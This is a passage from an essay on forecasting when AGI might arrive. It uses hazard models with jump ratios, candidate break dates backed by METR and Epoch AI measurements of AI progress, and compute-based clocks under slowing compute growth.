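Let x be the yearly hazard before the break and r × x the hazard since, where r is the jump ratio. The forecaster describes their uncertainty about x with a Gamma distribution, a standard choice for an unknown rate. Gamma(a, b) has a mean of a/b and behaves like a record of a events in b years, so Gamma(1, 300) represents one imaginary arrival in 300 years. It is the continuous counterpart of Davidson's 1/300 with one virtual success, and its density at x is proportional to e^(−300x).

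If the hazard was x, the chance of no AGI in the 56 years from 1957 to 2012 was e^(−56x), and the chance of none in the 14 years from 2013 to 2026 was e^(−14rx). Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by both:

e^(−300x) × e^(−56x) × e^(−14rx) = e^(−(356 + 14r)x)

This has the shape of Gamma(1, 356 + 14r). To forecast, we average e^(−rxt), the chance of t more years without AGI, over that distribution:

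S(t) = (356 + 14r)/(356 + 14r + rt)

For a fivefold jump (r = 5), 356 + 14r is 426. The chance that AGI doesn't arrive in the 13 years to the end of 2039 is 426/491, so the chance that it does is 13.2%.

| Jump ratio r | Predictive hazard at end of 2026 | AGI by end of 2039 | AGI by end of 2100 | Points in 2040–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no jump) | 0.27% | 3.4% | 16.7% | 13.3 |
| 5 | 1.17% | 13.2% | 46.5% | 33.2 |
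| 20 | 3.14% | 29.0% | 69.9% | 40.9 |
| Restarted clock | 7.14% | 48.1% | 84.1% | 36.0 |

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by r turns it back into Sevilla and Erdil's rule, 1/(1 + t/T), with an effective record of

T = 14 + 356/r

If the hazard jumps by a factor of r at the break, each year since the break counts in full and each earlier year, real or imaginary, counts as 1/r of a year. The effective record is 370 years with no jump, 85.2 with a fivefold jump and 31.8 with a twentyfold jump. Davidson's weights for the seven millennia before 1956 follow the same idea, and they imply an average hazard over that period of between a fiftieth and a thirtieth of the modern one.

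As r grows, the effective record shrinks towards 14 years, so the linked model becomes the restarted clock when the jump is infinitely large. But a jump that large would have made AGI certain to arrive before now. The linked model therefore approaches 48.1% only at ratios that the absence of AGI since 2012 is strong evidence against.

A twentyfold jump in the true hazard raises the predictive hazard less than twelvefold, from 0.27% to 3.14%. This is because the 14 years without AGI since 2012 are stronger evidence against a high rate than against a low one, so they lower the estimate more when the jump is large. The updating continues after 2026. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2100, the predictive hazard falls to 0.95% with a twentyfold jump but barely changes without a jump.

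The prior on x still matters. For the same fivefold jump, the top of Davidson's range (1/100) gives a 22.3% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 and a 62.1% chance that it arrives by 2100, while the bottom (1/1000) gives 5.5% and 24.7%.

Medical statisticians usually link the rates more loosely than this. *Blended Survival Curves* (2022), a paper on forecasting survival beyond the end of clinical trials, treats each interval's hazard as the previous one plus a random step that averages zero. *Extrapolation of Relative Treatment Effects using Change-point Survival Models* (2024) discusses a similar link, in which the prior for each interval can be centred on the value from the interval before. Evidence from earlier intervals then informs later ones, which responds to the criticism that a piecewise model's forecast uses only the last interval. For AGI, a forecaster can link the rates loosely by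 assigning probabilities to a range of values for r, then updating those probabilities from the record.

### Seventy empty years say little about the jump

Seventy years without AGI changes the probabilities of different jump sizes very little. The model's prior probability of such a record is 300/(356 + 14r), where r is the factor by which the hazard jumps. That is 0.81 with no jump, 0.70 with a fivefold jump and 0.47 with a twentyfold jump. The record therefore favours no jump over a twentyfold jump by only 1.7 to 1. If the two were considered equally likely beforehand, the twentyfold jump would now have a 37% chance.

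All the evidence about r comes from the 14 years since the break, because the probability that AGI would not arrive in the 56 years before it is the same for every value of r. A forecaster who expected a twentyfold jump at the end of 2012 would have given AGI a 44% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, so its failure to arrive is about as surprising as losing a coin toss. The chance was 16% with a fivefold jump and 4% with no jump.

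Waiting longer adds only limited evidence about the size of the jump, because the old hazard, x, is also unknown. If AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2100, the evidence for no jump over a twentyfold jump will have grown to only 4.8 to 1. After decades without AGI, a forecaster can keep the twentyfold jump and conclude that x was lower than previously thought. Only the product r × x affects what happens after the break, and many pairs of values give the same product.

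The little evidence in the record also favours lower ratios, because a record without AGI always fits a low hazard best. The probability of seventy years without AGI is 0.84 if the hazard fell to a fifth of its old value in 2012, slightly higher than if it stayed the same. Few people who follow AI would take this as a sign that AGI became harder to build. The record doesn't rule out a large upward jump, but it gives no reason to believe in one.

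Hardcastle, Livingstone and Baio (2025), in *Diffusion piecewise exponential models for survival extrapolation using Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo*, face a milder form of the problem. They write for the bodies that decide which treatments public health services should pay for. These bodies often have to judge a cancer drug before most of the patients in its trial have died. In one example, 65 of 191 colon cancer patients died within the three years of data. Even so, they argue that forecasts beyond the data depend on the model and the prior, and that only an informative prior can make them sensible. The argument applies more strongly to AGI, where there is one subject and no events.

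### Averaging over ratios and dates

A forecaster who can't settle on a jump ratio can average over several. Suppose they start with equal weights on ratios of 1, 5 and 20. They then multiply each weight by the probability of the empty record under that ratio (0.81, 0.70 and 0.47 respectively) and rescale the weights to sum to one, which gives 41%, 35% and 24%. The forecast for any date is the weighted average of the three forecasts, which puts the chance of AGI arriving at 13.0% by 2039 and 39.9% by 2100.

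Skipping the reweighting would give 15.2% and 44.4%. Davidson insists on reweighting when he averages over different first-trial probabilities, where it can matter much more. With equal initial weights on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, his forecast for 2036 is 9.5% without the reweighting and 5.4% with it, because a first-trial probability of 1/10 implies that AGI should have arrived long ago. The adjustment is smaller for jump ratios because the absence of AGI so far isn't very surprising under any of the three.

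The weights also have to change as the forecast moves into the future. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2100, the weight on no jump will have risen to 57% and the weight on a twentyfold jump will have fallen to 12%. Averaging the survival curves updates the weights automatically, whereas averaging the three hazards with fixed 2026 weights would make the later forecasts too high. The correct predictive hazard falls from 1.27% at the end of 2026 to 0.91% at the end of 2039 and 0.44% at the end of 2100, partly because the forecaster learns more about x and partly because the higher ratios lose weight.

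The evidence barely changes the weights, so the forecast depends on their initial values. Initial weights of 60%, 30% and 10% on ratios of 1, 5 and 20 give a 7.8% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 28.5% chance by 2100. With the same model, break date and history of AI research, reversing the weights so that a twentyfold jump gets 60% raises the chance by 2039 to 19.6%, a factor of 2.5, and the chance by 2100 to 53.8%.

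An uncertain break date requires the same procedure. If the break came k years before the end of 2026, the posterior for x is Gamma(1, 370 + k(r − 1)). A later break raises the chance of AGI by 2039 because fewer years without AGI count against the new rate. For a fivefold jump, the chance is 12.1% if the break came at the end of 2000, 13.2% for 2012 and 14.4% for 2022. The date matters more for a twentyfold jump, where the corresponding chances are 23.1%, 29.0% and 36.8%.

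With equal initial weights on all nine combinations of date and ratio, AGI has a 13.7% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 40.7% chance by 2100. Both figures are within one percentage point of the results when the break is fixed at the end of 2012. Updating on the record changes the weights on the three dates from 33% each to 30% for 2000, 33% for 2012 and 37% for 2022. *Extrapolation of Relative Treatment Effects using Change-point Survival Models* treats a nearly flat posterior like this as a sign that the data contain little information about the date. The slightly higher weight on 2022 shouldn't count as evidence that something happened then, because any record without AGI favours a late upward jump over an early one.

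Davidson also averages over dates, but his model has no jump ratio. His central estimate puts 85% of the weight on a count that starts in 1956 and 15% on one that starts in 2000, while his high-end estimate puts 80% on the 2000 start. A later start in his model removes failures from the record without changing the first-trial probability, whereas a later break in the two-era model keeps every failure but changes how much each one counts.

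### Breaks still to come

So far the hazard has jumped once and then followed its new rule until 2100. Hardcastle and colleagues report that holding the last estimated rate for the whole future has proved controversial in medical statistics, because it relies on the model chosen for the observed years and ignores other knowledge about the long run. It can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. A 2023 paper on *survextrap*, a software package for such forecasts, extends five years of trial data to twenty. The forecast is fairly certain if the hazard stays constant after year five and very uncertain if it can change in any direction, although both versions describe the trial data in the same way.

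To allow for future breaks, the forecaster needs rules for when they occur and how large they are. Hardcastle and colleagues let breaks occur at random at some average rate (a Poisson process). At each break, the hazard changes by a random amount, which can include a pull towards values that experts find plausible. The breaks seen in the data help set the rate of future ones. The more often the hazard changed while patients were under observation, the sooner the forecast comes to depend on the experts' opinion rather than the last observed hazard.

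For AGI, one break in the seventy years since 1956 suggests a rate of about one break every seventy years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more break is 17% by the end of 2039 and 65% by the end of 2100. The table starts from the two-era model, in which the hazard jumps fivefold at the end of 2012. It allows at most one further break, which multiplies or divides the hazard by five.

| Next break | AGI by end of 2039 | AGI by end of 2100 |
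|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 46.5% |
| Equally likely to raise or lower the hazard fivefold | 14.3% | 49.7% |
| Always lowers it fivefold | 12.4% | 36.0% |
| Always raises it fivefold | 16.2% | 63.4% |

If future breaks are equally likely to raise or lower the hazard, they raise today's forecast only slightly, because multiplying a small hazard by five adds more than dividing it by five takes away. If the forecaster knows which way the next break will go, the chance of AGI by 2039 changes by at most three percentage points, but the chance by 2100 can change by 17.

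*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) found a similar dependence on the horizon when forecasting interest rates on US Treasury bills. Its model, which learns from the size and spacing of past breaks and allows new ones, beat methods that ignored breaks, especially at long horizons. The history of interest rates contained past breaks to learn from, and each forecast could be checked against the actual rate. AI research offers perhaps one or two breaks, and nobody has observed the hazard on either side of them. Forecasters therefore have to argue for the direction of the next break from what drives AI research and whether that can continue.

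## Which dates have a claim to be breaks between eras?

The main candidates for breaks are 1956, about 2000, about 2012, 2024 and 2026. Researchers have measured the inputs to AI research, such as computing power, and the speed at which AI systems improve, but nobody observed the hazard of AGI itself change at any of these dates. The quality of the evidence varies a lot from one date to the next.

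### 1956 and 2000

The case for a break in 1956 is strong, although no measured data series supports it. Hardly anyone was trying to build AGI before the Dartmouth workshop, so the hazard must have been close to zero. The workshop's proposal started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and a research field that aimed to build such machines followed. The exact year matters little, since the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives a 14.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2039 if the count starts at the end of 1950, and 16.5% if it starts at the end of 1960.

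Davidson's date of 2000 marks when computation on the scale of a human brain became affordable. Computing had been getting cheaper for decades, and its price could reach that level without any change in the trend. The hazard can still jump during a steady decline in price if AGI needs some minimum amount of computation. Davidson puts half the weight on a late start of this kind in some versions of his model that count trials by growth in computing power.

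The threshold is hard to date because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. If the price of computing halves every two years, an estimate ten times too low puts the break nearly seven years too early. Training a system takes far more computation than running it, so a threshold for training would come later.

### Deep learning and the growth of computing power

The break around 2012 is the earliest one with measurements on both sides. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the computation used to train 123 notable AI systems since the 1950s. Until about 2010, it doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as chips improved. Once deep learning took off, it doubled roughly every six months. A third era began in late 2015, when companies started to train models with 10 to 100 times the computation of other systems.

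Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. These Epoch AI figures cover chips for every use, including serving customers, so they don't show that the growth of training runs has slowed since the 2010s.

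The 2012 break is a change in the growth of computation, which is an input to AI progress. Faster growth in computation does not necessarily speed progress toward AGI by the same factor. The later candidates rest on tests of what AI systems can do or predict, which is closer to what a forecaster needs.

### 2024: reasoning models

In 2024 AI developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for successful attempts. Scores on two measures of capability began to rise faster at about the same time. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The best ECI score began to rise roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024.

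The other measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR uses to track progress on software tasks. It is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports an updated doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, which raises the annual growth factor from 3.3 to about 10. METR had already suspected a change in 2024, but it had data from only six models. The AI Futures Project settled on slightly longer doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

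Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for the 2024 break in four metrics and found it in three. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training may not have focused on such conditions. If so, the break applies to the kinds of task that developers trained for, which may be a narrower range than AGI requires.

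In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the ECI trend by company. Only OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024. They overtook everyone else's, so for a while OpenAI's trend was also the trend of the whole frontier. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models roughly doubled in late 2025, as that of OpenAI's had in 2024. On this account, each company sped up once, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024. A hazard model that includes both breaks as successive doublings therefore counts one change twice.

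### 2026: pretraining loss

The largest measured break is also the most recent. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, which is a word or piece of a word (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower loss means better prediction.

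*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on text from its own codebase that it kept out of training. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. These rates mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. Under the usual scaling laws, each doubling of computation lowers loss by less than the one before, so a steady rise in computation should have made loss fall more slowly over time.

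The factor of seven may be unreliable for several reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI says the test set is small. Raschka would like to see the same plot against the computation used in training, because the published one can't show whether OpenAI trained its models better or just trained them more.

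The old rate may also have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had only slightly lower loss than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as the older GPT-4.5. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's view, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing power it already had, which would make the fall in loss a one-off recovery.

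This explanation only partly fits the numbers. Nine months at the new rate lower loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Two delayed years at the old rate account for 0.044 of that. But if the trouble had already lowered the old rate, two years at a normal rate might account for most of the fall. The next few models will help to distinguish a recovery from a faster rate of research, because a recovery would end once the delayed progress had been made up.

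Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from RL. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about RL in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he also publishes Anthropic's loss curve.

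Conversely, the 2026 break in loss has no clear counterpart in ECI. METR suggested in December that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so better prediction doesn't necessarily raise every model's benchmark score equally (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2's record ECI score of 174 in November was above the previous trend for reasoning models, but a single high score can't establish a new slope.

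### Anthropic at twice its old pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at the company, including about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing. Its main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This puts the break in late 2025, although METR published the estimate a year later.

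Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who also brought their forecasts forward, calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. Applying the same share to METR's outer figures gives 1.2 and 2.6. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding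 Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The benchmarks are also close to saturated. nostalgebraist proposes a simpler cause, that large-scale RL sped up Anthropic's progress a year after it sped up OpenAI's. This is compatible with METR's view, which allows for other factors in late 2025. METR's 80% refers to the acceleration as of October 2026, by which time AI could have become the main cause.

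The shape of the break is uncertain too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with other trend lines and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matched the data well. A jump brings AGI closer once, while a steeper slope speeds up all later progress.

### From speed to hazard

All of these studies measure how fast something moves, and a hazard also depends on how far it has to go. Let x be the progress made so far on some scale and v the speed, in units of progress per year. A forecaster who doesn't know how much progress AGI requires can assign a chance g(x) that it arrives with the next small unit of progress, given that it has not arrived yet. The yearly hazard is then

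h(t) = g(x(t)) × v(t)

If the speed suddenly doubles, the hazard doubles at that moment. How the hazard changes afterwards depends on g, which none of the studies measured. To compare some possibilities, let one unit be the progress AI made in a year at its old pace, and suppose the speed doubles permanently at the end of 2026.

| Belief about the progress still needed | Speed | Points in 2027–2039 | Points in 2040–2100 |
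|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit has the same 1% hazard | Old | 12.2 | 40.1 |
| Each unit has the same 1% hazard | Doubled | 22.9 | 54.3 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 100 units, equally likely | Old | 13.0 | 61.0 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 100 units, equally likely | Doubled | 26.0 | 74.0 |
| Exactly 50 units | Old | 0 | 100 |
| Exactly 50 units | Doubled | 0 | 100 |

If a forecaster is certain that AGI is 50 units away, doubling the speed of progress moves its forecast arrival from 2076 to 2051 but leaves the hazard in the 2030s at zero. If the distance is equally likely to be anything up to 100 units, the hazard doubles at once and then rises further above its old path, because AI covers the remaining distance faster. By the end of 2039, the hazard is 2.7% a year at the doubled speed and 1.15% at the old one. The hazard doubles and stays at twice its old level only if g is constant.

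Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That conclusion depends on assumptions about both how much more progress superintelligence requires and how fast that progress will happen.

How long the faster pace lasts matters even more. Suppose that loss is the right scale and that g is constant at 1% per unit. If the 2026 pace of 7.1 units a year continues, AGI has a 60.3% chance of arriving by the end of 2039. If the faster pace was a recovery that has already ended, the chance is 12.2%, the same as if 2026 had been an ordinary year. The extra progress in 2026 did not produce AGI, and with a constant g it does not change the chance that later progress will.

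*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that none of these scales has meaningful units, so a ten-point gain on the ECI, like a ten-point gain in IQ, need not represent the same improvement at different places on the scale. The post also suggests that a shared measurement flaw may explain why ECI and time horizons both sped up in 2024, in which case they don't corroborate each other.

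The objection to units is weaker for a sharp break than for a gradual one. Smoothly stretching or squeezing a scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If capability depended only on loss, a sevenfold break in loss would produce a sevenfold break in capability at the same date. The ECI has no such break in 2026. Either the sevenfold figure is partly an artefact, or much of what the ECI measures comes from something other than pretraining, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 suggests. Either way, a jump ratio of about two since 2024 has better support than a ratio of seven since February 2026.

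### Choosing a date in hindsight

Everyone who proposed these breaks had already seen the data. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* pointed out that two connected lines always fit at least as well as one, since the extra line can bend towards the last point. Searching for the best date makes a false break more likely. If a researcher tries 20 dates and each has an independent 5% chance of looking like a break by luck, at least one will look like a break 64% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Epoch AI guards against this by comparing its curves on data left out of the fit.

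The choice of date also determines how many years without AGI a hazard model counts against the new era. The table gives the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2039 or 2100 under the restarted clock, which ignores failures before the break, and the linked model, which keeps them. The linked model again starts from 1/300 and uses the measured change in speed as its jump ratio, which assumes that g is constant. Each row treats its break as the only one.

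| Break at the end of | Years without AGI since | Restarted clock, 2039 | Change in speed | Linked model, 2039 | Linked model, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (training computation) | 14 | 48.1% | 3.3 | 9.6% | 37.8% |
| 2024 (ECI) | 2 | 86.7% | 2 | 6.5% | 28.5% |
| February 2026 (loss) | 0.83 | 94.0% | 7.1 | 19.7% | 58.3% |

Under the restarted clock, moving the break from 2012 to February 2026 nearly doubles the chance of AGI by 2039. It also puts the chance of AGI arriving in 2027 alone at 55%, similar to the 50% chance that the 2012 restart gave for 2014. Forecasters who restart the clock at each apparent acceleration will therefore always predict that AGI is imminent.

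The linked model is much less sensitive to the date itself. With the speed ratio held at 7.1, a break at the end of 2012 gives a 16.9% chance by 2039, compared with 19.7% for a break in February 2026. But a forecaster who picks a date usually also picks the measurement that goes with it, and the measurements differ far more than the dates do. Forecasters can guard against this by choosing the metric first, for reasons related to AGI, and only then looking for a break in it.

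Waiting also makes it easier to judge whether a break has occurred. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it too early to tell whether Anthropic's Mythos marked a break, since it was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training computation might explain it. METR later had data on several Anthropic models and could rule out faster growth in computation as the cause, but its estimate still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

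## What happens to the hazard when compute growth slows?

Most breaks researchers have measured so far are accelerations, but the next one may be a slowdown. Since about 2010, developers have increased the compute used in notable training runs roughly fourfold a year. They can't do this indefinitely, because the runs would soon need more chips, electricity and money than the world can supply. If AGI becomes more likely mainly because training runs get bigger, its hazard should fall when that growth slows.

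### A clock that runs on compute

A calendar clock gives AGI the same chance of arriving in every year. A compute clock gives it the same chance with every tenfold increase in the computation, or compute, that goes into the largest training run. Let k be the hazard per tenfold and g(t) the number of tenfolds gained in year t. The yearly hazard is then

h(t) = k × g(t)

and the survival probability is e^(−kG), where G is the total number of tenfolds gained since the start. It makes no difference how long they take. A change in the growth of compute creates a new era by itself, so the forecaster needs a forecast of compute but no separate break date or jump ratio.

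Suppose each tenfold increase in compute has a 20% chance of producing AGI. Then k, the hazard per tenfold increase, is 0.223, since e^(−0.223) is 0.8. Fourfold annual growth equals 0.602 tenfold increases a year (the base-10 logarithm of 4), so the hazard is 0.223 × 0.602, or 13.4% a year. If growth slows at the end of 2030 to 0.15 tenfold increases a year, or 41% a year, the hazard immediately drops to 3.3% a year.

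AGI then has a 41.6% chance of arriving in the four years to the end of 2030, but the total rises only to 56.8% over the next nine years. 2030 contributes 8.4 percentage points to the total, and 2031 contributes 1.9. Each year's contribution would also shrink under a constant hazard, but never by three-quarters in a single year.

The same assumptions give a 94.4% chance of AGI by the end of 2100. This figure deserves less trust, because it requires seventy years of growth at 0.15 tenfold increases a year, which would multiply compute about 30 billion times. A hazard that depends only on compute growth is also a poor guide if that growth stops. If it stopped at the end of 2060, the hazard would be zero from then on and the chance of AGI would stay at 78.6%, even if people kept trying hard to build it.

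### Davidson's three clocks

Davidson used clocks of this kind in 2021. On his research clock, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. On his compute clock, it is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run, so a tenfold increase contains about 231 trials. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 were 4% with a calendar-year clock, 8% with the research clock and 15% with the compute clock.

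Davidson counts percentage increases because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires. He also relies on a standard economic model of research, in which new ideas become harder to find as a field advances. There, each 1% increase in total research raises the level of technology by a roughly constant percentage. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials, so counting trials is equivalent to counting calendar years.

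AI research has grown faster than most fields. Davidson takes 4.3% a year as the typical growth rate, which was the average for the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at this rate gets the same forecast as under the calendar clock. For AI he uses about 11% a year, based on the number of published papers. At that rate, each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years.

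He converts compute into research using an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 44-fold, or 5.5 doublings, while total AI research roughly doubled. One doubling of research therefore equals about five doublings of compute, and a tenfold increase in compute counts as about 11 ordinary years.

With these conversions, the same formula works for all the clocks. The chance of AGI by 2036 is the number of ordinary years ahead divided by the sum of that number, the years of failure so far, and 300, the inverse of his first-trial probability of 1/300.

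| Clock | Ordinary years from 1957 to 2020 | Ordinary years from 2021 to 2036 | AGI by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Research | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| Compute, if the largest run in 2036 costs $100 million | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| Compute, if the largest run in 2036 costs $100 billion | 193 | 69 | 12% |

A faster clock adds past failures as well as future chances of success. It raises the forecast proportionally more when the first-trial probability is low, because past failures then barely lower the estimate. The compute clock with a $100 billion run raises the forecast for 2036 about fourfold, from 0.5% to 2.1%, if the first-trial probability is 1/3000, but only about twofold, from 12% to 23%, if it is 1/50.

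The two compute rows average 9.5%, so faster growth in compute doesn't explain all of the 15%. Davidson reached 15% by averaging this method with three others based on biology. One assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, about 10^24 operations. Another assumes a 50% chance by the time a run matches all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. The third spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10^21 to 10^41 and leaves 20% for larger runs.

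The last two methods start the count at 10^21 operations, which is enough to run a system the size of a brain for two weeks. They exclude earlier failures and average 18% and 22%. The figures of 4%, 8% and 15% therefore differ partly because the methods have different start dates. Davidson also calls the biological hypotheses highly speculative and doesn't literally believe any of them.

Events have favoured Davidson's more aggressive path for compute. GPT-3, the largest system when he wrote, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. His aggressive path reaches a $100 billion run in 2036, which would take about 6.5 × 10^29 operations at the prices he expected. Epoch AI thinks runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations will probably be possible by 2030. If developers carry them out by then, compute will have grown by 5.8 of the path's 6.3 orders of magnitude six years early. On a compute clock, that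 leaves only half an order of magnitude, and very little hazard, for 2031 to 2036, unless compute outgrows that path.

### Will growth slow around 2030?

Dwarkesh Patel drew the same conclusion without a formula in a June 2025 post (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He argued that training compute had grown more than fourfold a year and could not do so beyond this decade, "whether you look at chips, power, even fraction of raw GDP". After 2030, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy improvements. He concluded that the yearly probability of AGI would then fall sharply.

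Benjamin Todd had made a similar argument a few months earlier, with more detail on the limits:

- Money: the largest technology companies could afford the data centres for a run costing about $10 billion in 2028. Another tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the one after that trillions.
- Power: AI chips were on course to use about 4% of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would take 40%.
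- Chips: the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes all the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many, but fifty times as many would be a huge challenge.
- People: the research workforce can't keep doubling every one to three years.

Todd expected these limits to slow growth at some point between 2028 and 2032. He thought AI was about as likely as not to have transformative effects by around 2030, and said his estimate varied between 30% and 80% from day to day.

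By 2026, the first of these limits had eased. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year across the industry. Companies are spending the money that Todd thought would be hard to find, though it is going to many companies' chips rather than a single training run. But $1 trillion is close to 1% of world output, and another tenfold increase would take nearly a tenth of it. Investors might fund that if AI were already doing a large share of the world's work, but AI that capable would be close to AGI.

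Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total because much of the world's AI compute belongs to others. Epoch AI expects this to continue through 2026 but thinks that within a few years the two companies may hold so much of the total that they can grow only as fast as chip production. World AI capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the companies slowed from fourfold growth to that rate, the hazard in the example would fall from 13.4% to 9.3%, even if chip production had not slowed.

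Epoch AI expects developers to reach the limit on power first, followed by the limit on chip manufacturing. Training one model across several sites eases the power limit, because no single site has to supply all the electricity. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models this way, and companies plan to build several data centres of multiple gigawatts by 2030. But further growth requires new data centres and chip factories that take years to build, whereas in the early 2020s a developer could buy tens of thousands of chips and wait for delivery. Epoch AI expects these longer lead times to slow the growth of compute.

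The evidence that compute growth will eventually slow is much better than the evidence for when, and none of it singles out 2030 as the year of the break. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing exponentially until 2030, but its analysis ends there, so it can't show that growth stops then. A gradual slowdown is also more plausible than a sudden one.

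In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note, Thomas Kwa assumes that compute growth slows gradually. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and growth then drops to twofold in 2030 and declines steadily to 1.25-fold in 2058. The table uses a 20% chance of transformative AI per tenfold increase in compute for this path and two simpler ones, with growth continuing at 1.25-fold a year after 2058.

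| Growth of compute | Hazard in 2029 | Hazard in 2031 | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2039 | AGI by end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year throughout | 13.4% | 13.4% | 41.6% | 82.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Fourfold to 2030, then 0.15 tenfolds a year | 13.4% | 3.3% | 41.6% | 56.8% | 94.4% |
| 2.6-fold to 2029, then a gradual decline | 9.3% | 6.6% | 29.2% | 58.9% | 92.0% |

The sudden and gradual slowdowns give nearly the same chance of AGI by 2039 because they add nearly the same number of tenfold increases in compute, but they spread that chance differently over the 13 years. On the gradual path, the hazard falls by about two-fifths in ten years and is still 5.5% in 2039, so "craters" describes only the sudden path.

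### Do algorithms slow down too?

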